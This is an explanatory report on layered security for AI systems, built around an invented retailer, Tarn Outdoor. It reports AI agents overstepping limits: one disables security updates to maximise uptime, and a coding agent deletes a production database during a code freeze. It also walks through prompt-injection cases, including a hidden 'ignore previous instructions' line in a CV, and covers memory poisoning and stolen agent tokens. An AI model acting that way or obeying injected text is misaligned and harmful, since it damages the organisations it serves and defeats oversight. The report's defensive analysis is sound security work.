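# Layers of AI security: what identity, endpoint, network, application and data controls cover, and where they overlap

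## What is being protected, and what does it mean to protect it in layers?

AI system security is the part of computer security that protects software that relies on an AI model, and the data and accounts that software can reach. Most organisations approach it with products they already own, such as sign-in services, security software on laptops, firewalls and tools that look for sensitive files. Security teams sort these products into layers, and most fall into five: identity, endpoint, network, application and data. Protecting AI systems is separate from using AI to defend networks and from stopping attackers who use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives each of the three its own focus area.

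There is a fair case for starting with existing security products. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from cyber security agencies of five countries, advises against treating AI security as a separate discipline. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks, so they also face ordinary threats. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents to a NIST call for comments that established principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting. The amount of adaptation needed depends on which part of an AI system a product can reach.

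### The parts of an AI system

The model is at the centre of what is being protected. A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one until it has produced a reply. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email.

Application code does the rest. It assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and often retrieved documents relevant to that request. Many systems also have a memory, meaning notes that the code saves from earlier sessions and feeds back in later ones. Tools are functions that the code can run for the model, such as a mailbox search or a database update. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that those tools use to prove to other systems that they are authorized to act. The model only writes a request to use a tool, and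 the application code reads the request and carries it out, so a check between those steps can still block it.

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. It covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes chatbots that only look things up. In practice the labels are used inconsistently, so a system's list of tools is a better guide to its security than its label. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that adapts a general catalogue of security controls to AI ("super intelligence" is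 now the US government's official term for it), lists assistants and single agents as separate use cases, but Digital Health Insights, summarising the proposal, gives enterprise copilots as an example of a single agent.

### Three deployments at one company

Tarn Outdoor is an invented company that sells camping equipment online. It has three AI systems.

The first is an assistant built into the office suite that Tarn rents from a software vendor. Staff ask it to summarise email, find documents and draft replies. The vendor runs the model in its own cloud, where Tarn can change settings but cannot install anything. The assistant acts in that same cloud, in mailboxes, calendars and shared folders, with the permissions of the employee who is asking.

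The second is a coding agent, a program on a developer's laptop that reads source code, edits files and runs commands. It connects over the internet to a model run by an AI company. The agent can act on the laptop and on any system the developer's keys give it access to, which at Tarn includes the code repository and the cloud account.

Tarn's engineers built the third, a customer-service agent, in the company's own cloud account. The cloud provider runs the model as a metered service, and Tarn manages everything around it: the prompt, the store of policy documents, and the tools that look up orders and issue refunds. The agent acts in Tarn's order database and payment system. Of the three, only this agent can be messaged by anyone with a web browser, although strangers can also reach the office assistant by email.

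Tarn does not run the model in any of these cases. Someone else is responsible for any safety training the model has had, and Tarn has to put its own controls around the model.

### What can go wrong

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This attack is indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that it will later read.

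The attack works because the application code joins the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV into a single prompt. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Developers fix it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the data is never executed. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, calls this separation of code and data the "linchpin" of defence against several kinds of web attack. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to favour the instructions, or mark the CV as untrusted, but these measures only make an attack harder and don't rule it out. David C concludes that there may never be a complete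 fix, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its permissions for them.

It is less clear how common the attack is in practice. Prompt injection has topped the last three lists of risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the 2026 top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams spend heavily on stopping it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the danger were overrated. Serious cases do exist. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, describes one from 2025 in which a single crafted email extracted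 corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant much like Tarn's, without anyone clicking on anything.

Data can also leak without injected text, when staff paste confidential material into a model that should not receive it or a model repeats confidential material to a user who should not see it. OWASP ranks this risk second.

Stolen credentials let an attacker act under an agent's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that keys are easiest to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods or share them between agents. They also warn that an attacker's actions with a stolen key look like the agent's normal work.

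Excessive permissions turn a small failure into a large one. OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency, which also includes unnecessary functions and too much autonomy. It rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list of risks in 2026. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells products that protect against it, but the higher ranking is consistent with Bargury's claim.

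Third-party components expose a system to other people's mistakes and deliberate attacks. Attackers publish tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, or tamper with the legitimate ones. In another of Cycode's 2025 cases, a hijacked code contribution put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension, which went out to nearly a million developers.

Finally, an agent can do harm without an attacker, in which case a tool that looks for signs of an intruder will find none. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause restarts. NIST counts such behaviour among the security risks of agents, and Cycode describes a coding agent that deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

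### Controls, coverage, gaps and overlaps

A control is a measure that prevents or detects an unwanted event, or limits its damage. Its coverage is the set of attack steps that it can prevent, detect or limit in a given deployment. A gap is an attack step that no deployed control covers, and an overlap is a step that two or more controls cover.

Suppose an attack on Tarn has four steps. An outsider emails an employee a message with hidden instructions. The assistant reads the message while answering an unrelated question and follows the instructions. It searches the employee's files for supplier contracts, then sends what it finds to an outside address. A mail filter might catch the first step. A data loss prevention (DLP) tool, which recognises sensitive content and blocks or logs its movement, might catch the last. If a second filter also checks outgoing messages, the two controls overlap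 there. If nothing examines the middle two steps, they are gaps. The attacker needs all four steps, so Tarn can tolerate those gaps as long as a control on the first or last step works.

What a control covers depends on the deployment. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a device that records suspicious processes, file changes and connections and can stop them. It can monitor much of what the coding agent does on the developer's laptop, but it covers none of the email attack, because all four steps happen in the vendor's cloud.

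A control's enforcement point is the place where it can block an action, such as a laptop, a proxy or a tool call. Some controls have no enforcement point and only report activity.

Controls can prevent, detect or limit a loss. Suppose a customer talks the customer-service agent into refunding an order that never existed. A refund tool that rejects order numbers missing from the database prevents the loss. An alert on an unusual run of refunds detects the fraud after some of the money has gone. A £50 ceiling on each refund limits the loss from any one trick. Detection can come early because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, which is why David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. But it also depends on somebody responding in time, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

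Prevention is unreliable against prompt injection, so limiting the damage matters more than usual. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designers to assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. For coding agents, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, endorses running them in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), restricting their outbound connections and keeping login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. David C passes on a stricter rule, that a model should have only a party's privileges while reading that party's text. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would take away much of what Tarn's staff want from the office assistant, since almost every mailbox contains mail from strangers.

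### Defence in depth and zero trust

Defence in depth began as a military idea. NIST's *defense-in-depth* glossary entry defines it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up "variable barriers across multiple layers". An Omani definition in Fraunhofer's collection of official wordings, *Defence in Depth*, gives the purpose as guarding against the failure of a single component. Extra barriers also slow attackers, giving defenders time to notice and respond.

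Not every additional control is worth having. Two filters that both miss the same rephrased instruction give little more protection than one. Controls can also interfere with each other. Willison discusses a test in which a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude detected malware running on its machine and tried to shut it down. The automatic check on the agent's commands had let the malware start, then blocked the command that would have stopped it.

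Under zero trust, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company network. Older networks guarded the edge and trusted traffic inside it, so an attacker who got past the edge could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference document on the subject, assumes that the attacker is already inside. For each session, a decision point evaluates who or what is asking, the state of the device and the sensitivity of the resource, and an enforcement point then allows or refuses the connection. The requester gets the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource does not grant access to another.

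Rose and colleagues compare the enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone past the checkpoint is trusted, and the checkpoint can't impose any further rules on them, so the trusted area should be made smaller by moving the check closer to whatever needs protecting. An agent that gets its permissions once, at start-up, creates a very large trusted area because its later actions all rely on that one check. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, which lets the attacker reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

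Zero trust has a weakness when the requester is a model. Its checks establish that the right subject is making the request, from a healthy device, for something within its permissions. When a stranger's email prompts Tarn's assistant to search for contracts, the search passes all of these checks. Tight permissions still reduce what the search can find, but the checks don't identify who prompted it.

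### The five layers

Both ideas require a way to sort controls. The five layers follow the pillars that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses for zero trust, though the names differ slightly.

| Layer | What its controls do | A familiar product |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Establish who or what is making a request, and which resources it may use. | Single sign-on service |
| Endpoint | Watch and restrict the programs that run on a device. | EDR |
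| Network | Decide which connections may pass between systems, and inspect the traffic where they can read it. | Firewall |
| Application | Check requests and responses inside a piece of software or directly in front of it. | Web application firewall |
| Data | Find sensitive information and restrict who can read, copy or send it. | DLP |

A single product can span more than one of these rows. EDR can cut off a network connection, and a DLP tool may run on a laptop, in a proxy or inside the office suite, with different visibility into the data in each place.

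## How do the published models divide AI security into layers?

Government agencies, vendors and analyst firms have published several ways to sort the controls around an AI system besides identity, endpoint, network, application and data. Most sort them either by the kind of asset an organisation owns, such as accounts, devices and files, or by the components of the AI system, such as the model, the data it retrieves and the software that runs its tools. Security teams use these schemes to decide who is responsible for what, so a problem that fits none of a scheme's layers may end up with no owner.

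### Sorting by what an organisation owns

The five layers come from version 2.0 of the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its five pillars are Identity, Devices, Networks, Applications and Workloads, and Data. CISA wrote the model for federal bodies but recommends it to others too. Three capabilities apply to all five pillars: visibility and analytics (collecting and studying records of activity), automation and orchestration (using tools to carry out routine security work), and governance (setting and enforcing policies).

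Within each pillar, CISA describes four stages of maturity, from Traditional to Optimal. In access management, a Traditional organisation grants permanent access and reviews it periodically. An Optimal one automatically grants just enough access for a particular action, when someone needs it. By that measure, an agent that gets all its permissions at start-up is at the lowest stage.

The Devices pillar covers virtual assets as well as physical ones, and it lists AI models as an example of a cloud asset, alongside virtual machines, databases and virtual networks. A model therefore belongs in the inventory, and someone should check where it came from. An inventory entry records which model Tarn rents and from whom, but not what a customer's prompts could make the model do.

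CISA also leaves out recommendations on using AI within zero trust products. That exclusion concerns AI as a defensive tool, so it doesn't explain why there is so little on protecting AI. A likelier explanation is that CISA published version 2.0 in April 2023, when few organisations had agents to protect.

The pillars split Tarn's customer-service agent into pieces. The agent's service account goes under Identity, since CISA counts "non-person entities" as identities. The rented model goes under Devices, the connection to it under Networks, the code that assembles the prompt under Applications and Workloads, and the order records under Data. Each pillar's advice is sensible for its own piece, but none covers how the pieces work together, which is what a customer exploits by talking the agent into an undeserved refund.

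Microsoft kept the asset pillars and added one for AI to its Zero Trust Workshop, a planning exercise for security, IT and business staff. Its March 2026 blog post *New tools and guidance* introduced the pillar along with Zero Trust for AI. The pillar covers access to AI and the identities of agents, the sensitive data that AI uses and produces, the monitoring of AI use and behaviour, and governance. According to the post, the whole workshop has 700 security controls in 116 groups, but Microsoft doesn't say how many belong to the AI pillar.

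CISA's model already covers most of this under Identity, Data and the cross-cutting capabilities. It doesn't cover the behaviour of the AI itself, since its monitoring deals with users, devices, applications and network traffic. The AI pillar therefore mainly gathers existing kinds of control in one place, which Microsoft partly acknowledges by noting that the principles behind it aren't new.

Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI*, from June 2026, added guidance on AI memory, which has less precedent. It advises teams to treat memory as a security boundary, record where each memory came from and give users a way to control it. The same update brought AI checks to the Zero Trust Assessment, an automated tool that reads the settings and activity in a customer's Microsoft environment. Such a tool could flag an agent with too many permissions, but finding out whether a crafted email can get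 past the controls takes a test attack. The update also created a pillar for software development, and four of its 91 tasks concern AI coding tools, so some of Microsoft's AI guidance sits outside the AI pillar.

### Sorting by the parts of an AI system

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method of threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. It starts from the AI system itself and has seven layers. Huang (2025) set it out in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

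| MAESTRO layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | False data in the store that the agent searches |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or on-site systems that run the agent | An attacker moving from one server to another |
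| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Logs that expose confidential data |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that span the other layers, including AI used for security | An attacker taking over an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and each other | A malicious agent posing as a legitimate one |

A team using MAESTRO breaks its system into these layers and lists the threats to each. It then looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and impact, and plans its defences. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, someone exploits an infrastructure flaw to reach a running agent and plants malicious data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model at its next update. An organisation that divided security work by asset might give those steps to three different teams,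 none of which would see the whole attack.

MAESTRO suits a company that builds its own AI better than one that rents it. Tarn doesn't train its models, so it can do little about most of layer 1 beyond choosing its suppliers carefully. MAESTRO also has no layer for the device, although Tarn's coding agent runs on a laptop where it can reach the developer's keys. Huang puts attacks on agent identity in layer 7, alongside fake reviews and pricing fraud, where a team that manages sign-in might not think to look. Prompt injection isn't in any of the seven lists of threats, but it comes up later as the main danger to a conversational agent with few constraints.

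It is also unclear whether people use MAESTRO. A year after the first article, Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, praised it as a conceptual map but complained that developers were putting agents into production without threat models. They favor the framework, which makes their complaint more credible.

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, introduced AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management) in October 2022 and later extended it to agents, according to Bigeye's *AI TRiSM explained* (2026). AI TRiSM covers security as well as matters such as fairness and reliability. Gartner's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* describes four layers of technology.

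The top layer is AI governance. *A Guide to AI TRiSM*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, illustrates it with inventories, documentation and continuous assurance. The second layer, AI runtime inspection and enforcement, checks what goes into and out of AI systems while they run. The third layer, information governance, classifies content and sets rules for access and retention. The bottom layer, infrastructure and stack, includes hosting platforms and sandboxes. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists a fifth function, traditional technology protection, for security that isn't specific to AI.

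Gartner regards only the top two layers as new to AI, so AI TRiSM helps a buyer separate what a company probably has from what it probably lacks. It is less useful for working out where a control can go. For example, Tarn could put a runtime check around its customer-service agent, whose code it manages, but it can't install one inside the office assistant.

### AEGIS

Forrester, another analyst firm, launched AEGIS (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security) in August 2025 for executives who run corporate security. The framework doesn't fit neatly into either family. *Introducing AEGIS* names six domains: governance, risk and compliance; identity and access management; data security and privacy; application security; threat management; and zero trust architecture. CISA's model covers only the last of these.

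The contents of these domains are specific to agents, though several of the domains resemble the departments of a large security team. In TechTarget's summary, the identity domain says every agent should have an owner, its own credentials and a managed life from creation to retirement, and the governance domain includes automated detection of drift in an agent's behaviour. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* argues that companies can no longer run identity, data protection, software security and threat monitoring as separate disciplines, because agents blur the boundaries between them.

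Forrester sorts the technologies that can supply security controls into 23 domains, which cut across product categories. A tool that monitors an agent while it runs, for example, might serve controls against prompt injection, data theft and dangerous tool calls. Forrester therefore advises security teams to start with a missing or weak control, identify the kinds of technology that could supply it, and check whether a product they already own will do. Its analysts say that clients too often buy a product first and then look for a control it satisfies.

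### The models side by side

The table below matches each model's divisions to the five layers. The matches are approximate, especially for MAESTRO, because its layers are parts of a system, while the other models mostly divide security by type of control. A dash means the model has no division for that layer, though its publisher may still mention the subject.

| | Zero Trust Maturity Model | Zero Trust for AI | MAESTRO | AI TRiSM | AEGIS |
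|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Identity | Identity; part of AI | Part of agent ecosystem | Traditional technology protection | Identity and access management |
| **Endpoint** | Devices | Devices | — | Traditional technology protection | Part of zero trust architecture |
| **Network** | Networks | Network | Part of deployment and infrastructure | Infrastructure and stack | Part of zero trust architecture |
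| **Application** | Applications and workloads | DevSecOps (software development); part of infrastructure | Agent frameworks | AI runtime inspection and enforcement | Application security |
| **Data** | Data | Data; part of AI | Data operations | Information governance | Data security and privacy |
| **Spans all five** | Three cross-cutting capabilities | Security operations; part of AI | Evaluation and observability; security and compliance | AI governance | Governance, risk and compliance; threat management |
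| **No layer: model behaviour** | — | Part of AI | Foundation models | Part of AI runtime inspection | Part of governance, risk and compliance |
| **No layer: memory** | — | Part of AI, since June 2026 | Part of data operations | — | — |
| **No layer: trust between agents** | — | — | Agent ecosystem | — | — |

The models are most similar on data and differ most on endpoints. The AI-specific models hardly mention endpoints, perhaps because their publishers have cloud-based agents in mind.

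The last three rows are the difficult ones. Model behaviour has no layer because ordinary controls check everything around a decision but not the decision itself. Suppose a customer persuades Tarn's agent to refund a real order that doesn't qualify for a refund. The agent uses the right account, connects to the right system and supplies a valid order number, but the model wrongly judges that the refund should be made. An application control can compensate by checking the refund against Tarn's policy, but only if someone has written the policy as a rule that software can apply.

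Memory is dangerous because it influences what the model does later, but data controls mostly check whether information is sensitive and who may read it. If a customer got the agent to save a note that refunds to their account need no checks, the note would contain nothing confidential, and the agent would have been allowed to save it. Microsoft recommends recording where each note came from, which would at least let Tarn trace this one to a customer's message and delete it.

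Trust between agents resembles an identity problem, and Huang recommends mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. This would stop an impostor, but not an attacker who misuses a genuine agent's privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe such a scenario. A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Authentication succeeds because the procurement agent is genuine, and the logs look legitimate.

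### Should AI have a layer of its own?

In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing security frameworks. They say AI risks become harder to separate from other risks as organisations build AI into everyday processes. Existing frameworks also include proven practices, such as access management, continuous monitoring and incident response, and using them for AI means that the same rules apply to everything. The agencies think this matters most for AI agents, whose autonomy can make conventional weaknesses worse.

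In one of their own scenarios, someone outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because the organisation gave it write access to the entire file system. The remedies are to narrow the agent's access and to check whether the person asking has the authority to ask. Both are long-established controls, and neither requires an AI layer.

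NIST also builds on existing guidance. Its AI profile applies an existing framework, its control overlays adapt an existing catalogue, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to NIST's incident-response guidelines among the next steps.

Advocates of a separate layer reply that older frameworks rest on assumptions that AI makes false. One is that each component has a single role. Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one process may rightly trust it while another should treat it as a potential attacker. This breaks STRIDE, a widely used list of threat types that depends on classifying each component. A second assumption is that components behave predictably. Huang reviewed six established threat-modelling methods, including STRIDE, and found that none dealt adequately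 with autonomous decisions, attacks on machine learning or interactions between agents. A third is that the users are people. The summary of Forrester's report quoted in the podcast *Introducing Forrester’s AEGIS Framework* describes traditional security architectures as designed for "organizations built around people".

These arguments make a good case for new controls but a weaker one for a new layer. A company could add a check on tool calls to its application layer and a rule about agent accounts to its identity layer without creating a new category. In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge gaps in the security tools available for agents, and say that rules designed for human users don't always carry over to agents. Forrester says that existing tools already have many of the capabilities needed to secure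 agents.

The remaining question is largely who is responsible for what. An AI pillar makes someone responsible for model behaviour, memory and trust between agents, which might otherwise have no owner. It also adds a second owner for things that already had one. If Tarn set up an AI security team, both that team and the identity team could claim the customer-service agent's credentials, or each could assume that the other was changing them regularly. On balance, the agencies have the better case for most controls, because most of the table's AI-specific divisions overlap with a layer that organisations already manage. Model behaviour, memory and trust between agents still need a named owner, whether or not they get a pillar.

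Vendors' models, and their readings of models, tend to follow their product lines. Microsoft publishes a guide that matches its own products to each of CISA's pillars. Two vendors use AI TRiSM to make opposite sales pitches. Securiti, which sells data governance software, calls information governance the foundation of the rest of the model. Lasso, which sells tools that inspect AI systems while they run, concludes from the same model that security teams need dedicated AI products that go beyond traditional ones. Data security companies also read AEGIS in line with what they sell. BigID offers to secure agents "from the data up", and Cyera's *Forrester's AEGIS Framework* describes data visibility and classification as foundational.

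The companies' claims have some basis, since Gartner calls better information governance a prerequisite for AI and classes runtime inspection as new. But if both companies can put their own product at the centre of the same model, a buyer can't use that model to decide which product to get first. The analyst firms also have a commercial interest, because they sell advice about the markets they define.

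Evidence of what goes wrong would be a better guide, but these models contain little of it. Gartner predicts that through 2026 at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy rather than malicious attacks. This is only weak support for relying on existing data and access controls, because Gartner's category includes misguided behaviour by the AI, which is one of the things existing layers handle worst, as well as oversharing by staff. The figure is also a forecast, not a count of incidents.

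### The state of NIST's profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile could eventually give organisations a more neutral reference, though it sorts security work by purpose rather than by layer. It uses the six categories of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An agent's permissions and its network connections can both come under "protect", and the organisation has to work out which products protect them.

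The profile is still unfinished. Megas and colleagues published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 6,500 people had joined the community that contributed to it, but that security professionals had mixed first reactions, and some thought it fell short in places. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists further requests from a January 2026 workshop, including consistent AI terminology, more specific guidance based on risk, and a profile that stays stable over time. The last two are in tension because specific guidance on AI goes out of date quickly.

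NIST then held three online working sessions in April and May. The second, on 5 May, covered agents and zero trust, according to the agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The project has a new name, and its web page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, in line with the US government's switch to "super intelligence". NIST must release a public draft before the final version, and its 2025 roadmap allows for a second.

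## What can identity controls stop when an AI system acts?

All five published models include identity, and most companies ran sign-in services long before they had any AI. Identity controls limit what an agent can reach. They also affect whether anyone can tell afterwards who it acted for.

### Accounts for people and accounts for software

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Tarn's employees type a password and, under multi-factor login, also give a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Authorisation determines what they may do. A warehouse worker and an accountant can both sign in, but only the accountant can open the payroll. After sign-in, the service issues an access token, a piece of data that the browser or app presents with each later request in place of the password. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.) Controls in other layers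 also use the results of these identity checks. For example, zero trust network access (ZTNA) connects a verified user and device to a single application.

Privileged access management covers the accounts that could do the most damage, such as those of administrators. A typical product keeps their passwords in a vault, lends them out for a limited time and records what the borrower does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar arrangement for agents, in which an agent receives a "just-in-time" credential only when it needs to take a high-impact action and does not keep it afterwards.

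A non-human identity is an account or credential that belongs to software. The customer-service agent needs at least one, because it has no phone to receive a login code. These accounts are easy to lose track of, since they don't appear on the payroll and nobody closes them when an employee leaves. The agencies advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register. The organisation regularly compares the register with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

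Software can manage much of this automatically. SPIFFE, an open framework, gives each running program a cryptographic identity, so developers have less need to paste permanent keys into code. The software company Red Hat recommends SPIFFE for the internal parts of AI systems. Red Hat sells a product that runs it, but its advice to replace permanent keys with short-lived ones matches the agencies' advice.

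### One refund, from browser to payment system

Suppose a customer signs in to Tarn's website and asks the customer-service agent to refund a tent that arrived with a broken pole. The request passes through several systems, and each one receives a different credential.

| Step | Credential | What the receiving system can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to website | Password and one-time code, then a session token | Which customer is asking |
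| Website to the agent's code | The website's own key, with the customer's session token | Which application sent the message, and for which customer |
| Agent's code to the rented model | A key for Tarn's cloud account | That Tarn is the client |
| Agent's code to the refund tool | Depends on the design | The customer, the agent or both |
| Refund tool to the payment system | The tool's own key | That Tarn's refund tool is asking |

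The model has no credential in this chain. The agent's code presents the credentials needed to make a refund, and Red Hat advises that ordinary software, never the model, should decide whether to allow one. Red Hat recommends that this software check in the agent's code before the tool runs and again in the tool itself, in case someone has misconfigured or bypassed the first check.

By the last step, the request no longer identifies the customer. The payment system can tell only that the request to send money came from a legitimate Tarn tool, so it relies on the refund tool having checked who asked for the refund. What the refund tool can check depends on how Tarn gives the agent its authority.

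### Three ways to give an agent authority

The agent could use the customer's session by passing the customer's own token to the refund tool. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to another without sharing a password. Within the rights the token grants, the agent is indistinguishable from the customer. The advantage is that the agent can't open other people's orders if the customer can't. But if the customer later denies asking for a refund, the tool's log won't show whether the customer clicked a button or the agent misread a message.

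Tarn could instead give the agent one service account with access to every order. This is the easiest design to build because the same key works for every conversation. It is also the riskiest, because a customer who tricks the agent may be able to reach anyone's order. Red Hat counts a single powerful agent credential among the most dangerous patterns in AI systems. The log shows that the agent made the refund but not for whom, so an investigator has to match the log against the agent's own records, if Tarn kept any.

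The third design, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, gives the agent its own identity and lets it use a customer's rights for one task. The agent's code sends an authorisation server two tokens, one for the customer and one for itself, and specifies the service it will call and the permission it needs. The server validates both tokens and applies Tarn's policy on whether this agent may act for this customer. It then issues a new token with the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The new token works only at the refund tool and expires quickly, after sixty seconds in one of the standard's examples.

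| Design | What a tricked agent can reach | What the refund tool's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed session | Whatever this customer can reach | "Customer 4471 refunded order 9032" |
| Shared service account | Every customer's orders | "Support agent refunded order 9032" |
| Own identity, delegated rights | What this customer can reach and this task needs | "Support agent, for customer 4471, refunded order 9032" |

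Delegation is the best of the three for refunds, though it takes more work because Tarn needs an authorisation server that supports token exchange, and tools that read the extra field. A read-only service account would be enough for a task such as looking up the public returns policy.

With token exchange, an agent can also request more access than it needs, because a request covers every combination of the permissions and services it lists. Asking for three permissions at four services means asking for 12 rights, even if the agent needs only two. Requesting a separate token for each call avoids this. Cancelling the customer's original token also doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. The new token may therefore keep working until it expires, which is a small problem if that takes a minute but a larger one if it takes all day.

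Identity controls are harder to apply to chains of agents. If the customer-service agent hands the refund to a second agent, the next token can list both in order. However, the standard requires the receiving service to base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can therefore trace the request back to the customer-service agent, but a refund tool that follows the standard can't use that agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the request.

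Logs from different products may not match either. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an independent proposal for a new standard, existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors. McGuinness wants tokens to distinguish the registered application, the party who gave the authority and the actor using it. Without an agreed format, Tarn could do everything right in its own systems and still lose the customer's identity when a request reaches a supplier.

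Some companies now offer ready-made controls for agent identity. For example, Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring of an agent's identity, authority and access, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from an AI chat agent to copy data from its customers' accounts. The agent, Drift, belongs to the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. OAuth tokens for these connections let Drift reach the data without anyone signing in again.

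Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's account of the theft, which draws on an investigation that Salesloft commissioned from Google's security firm Mandiant. The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack*, an alert from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, instead suggests phishing or social engineering, but Mandiant's version is more specific and comes from the commissioned investigation.

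From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large volumes of Salesforce data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Companies had left such secrets in places like support cases, so one stolen token could lead to further break-ins.

FINRA says the attack "impacted" more than 700 organisations, which is the usual figure, but Google had told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The true number of thefts probably lies between these two figures, since companies often have reasons not to announce a breach.

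Multi-factor login didn't stop the attackers because they never had to log in. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes the same weakness in a related campaign, in which callers talked employees into approving a malicious app. An approved app's access bypasses multi-factor login, password resets and login monitoring. Because Salesforce issued the tokens, the app's activity can look like that of a trusted integration.

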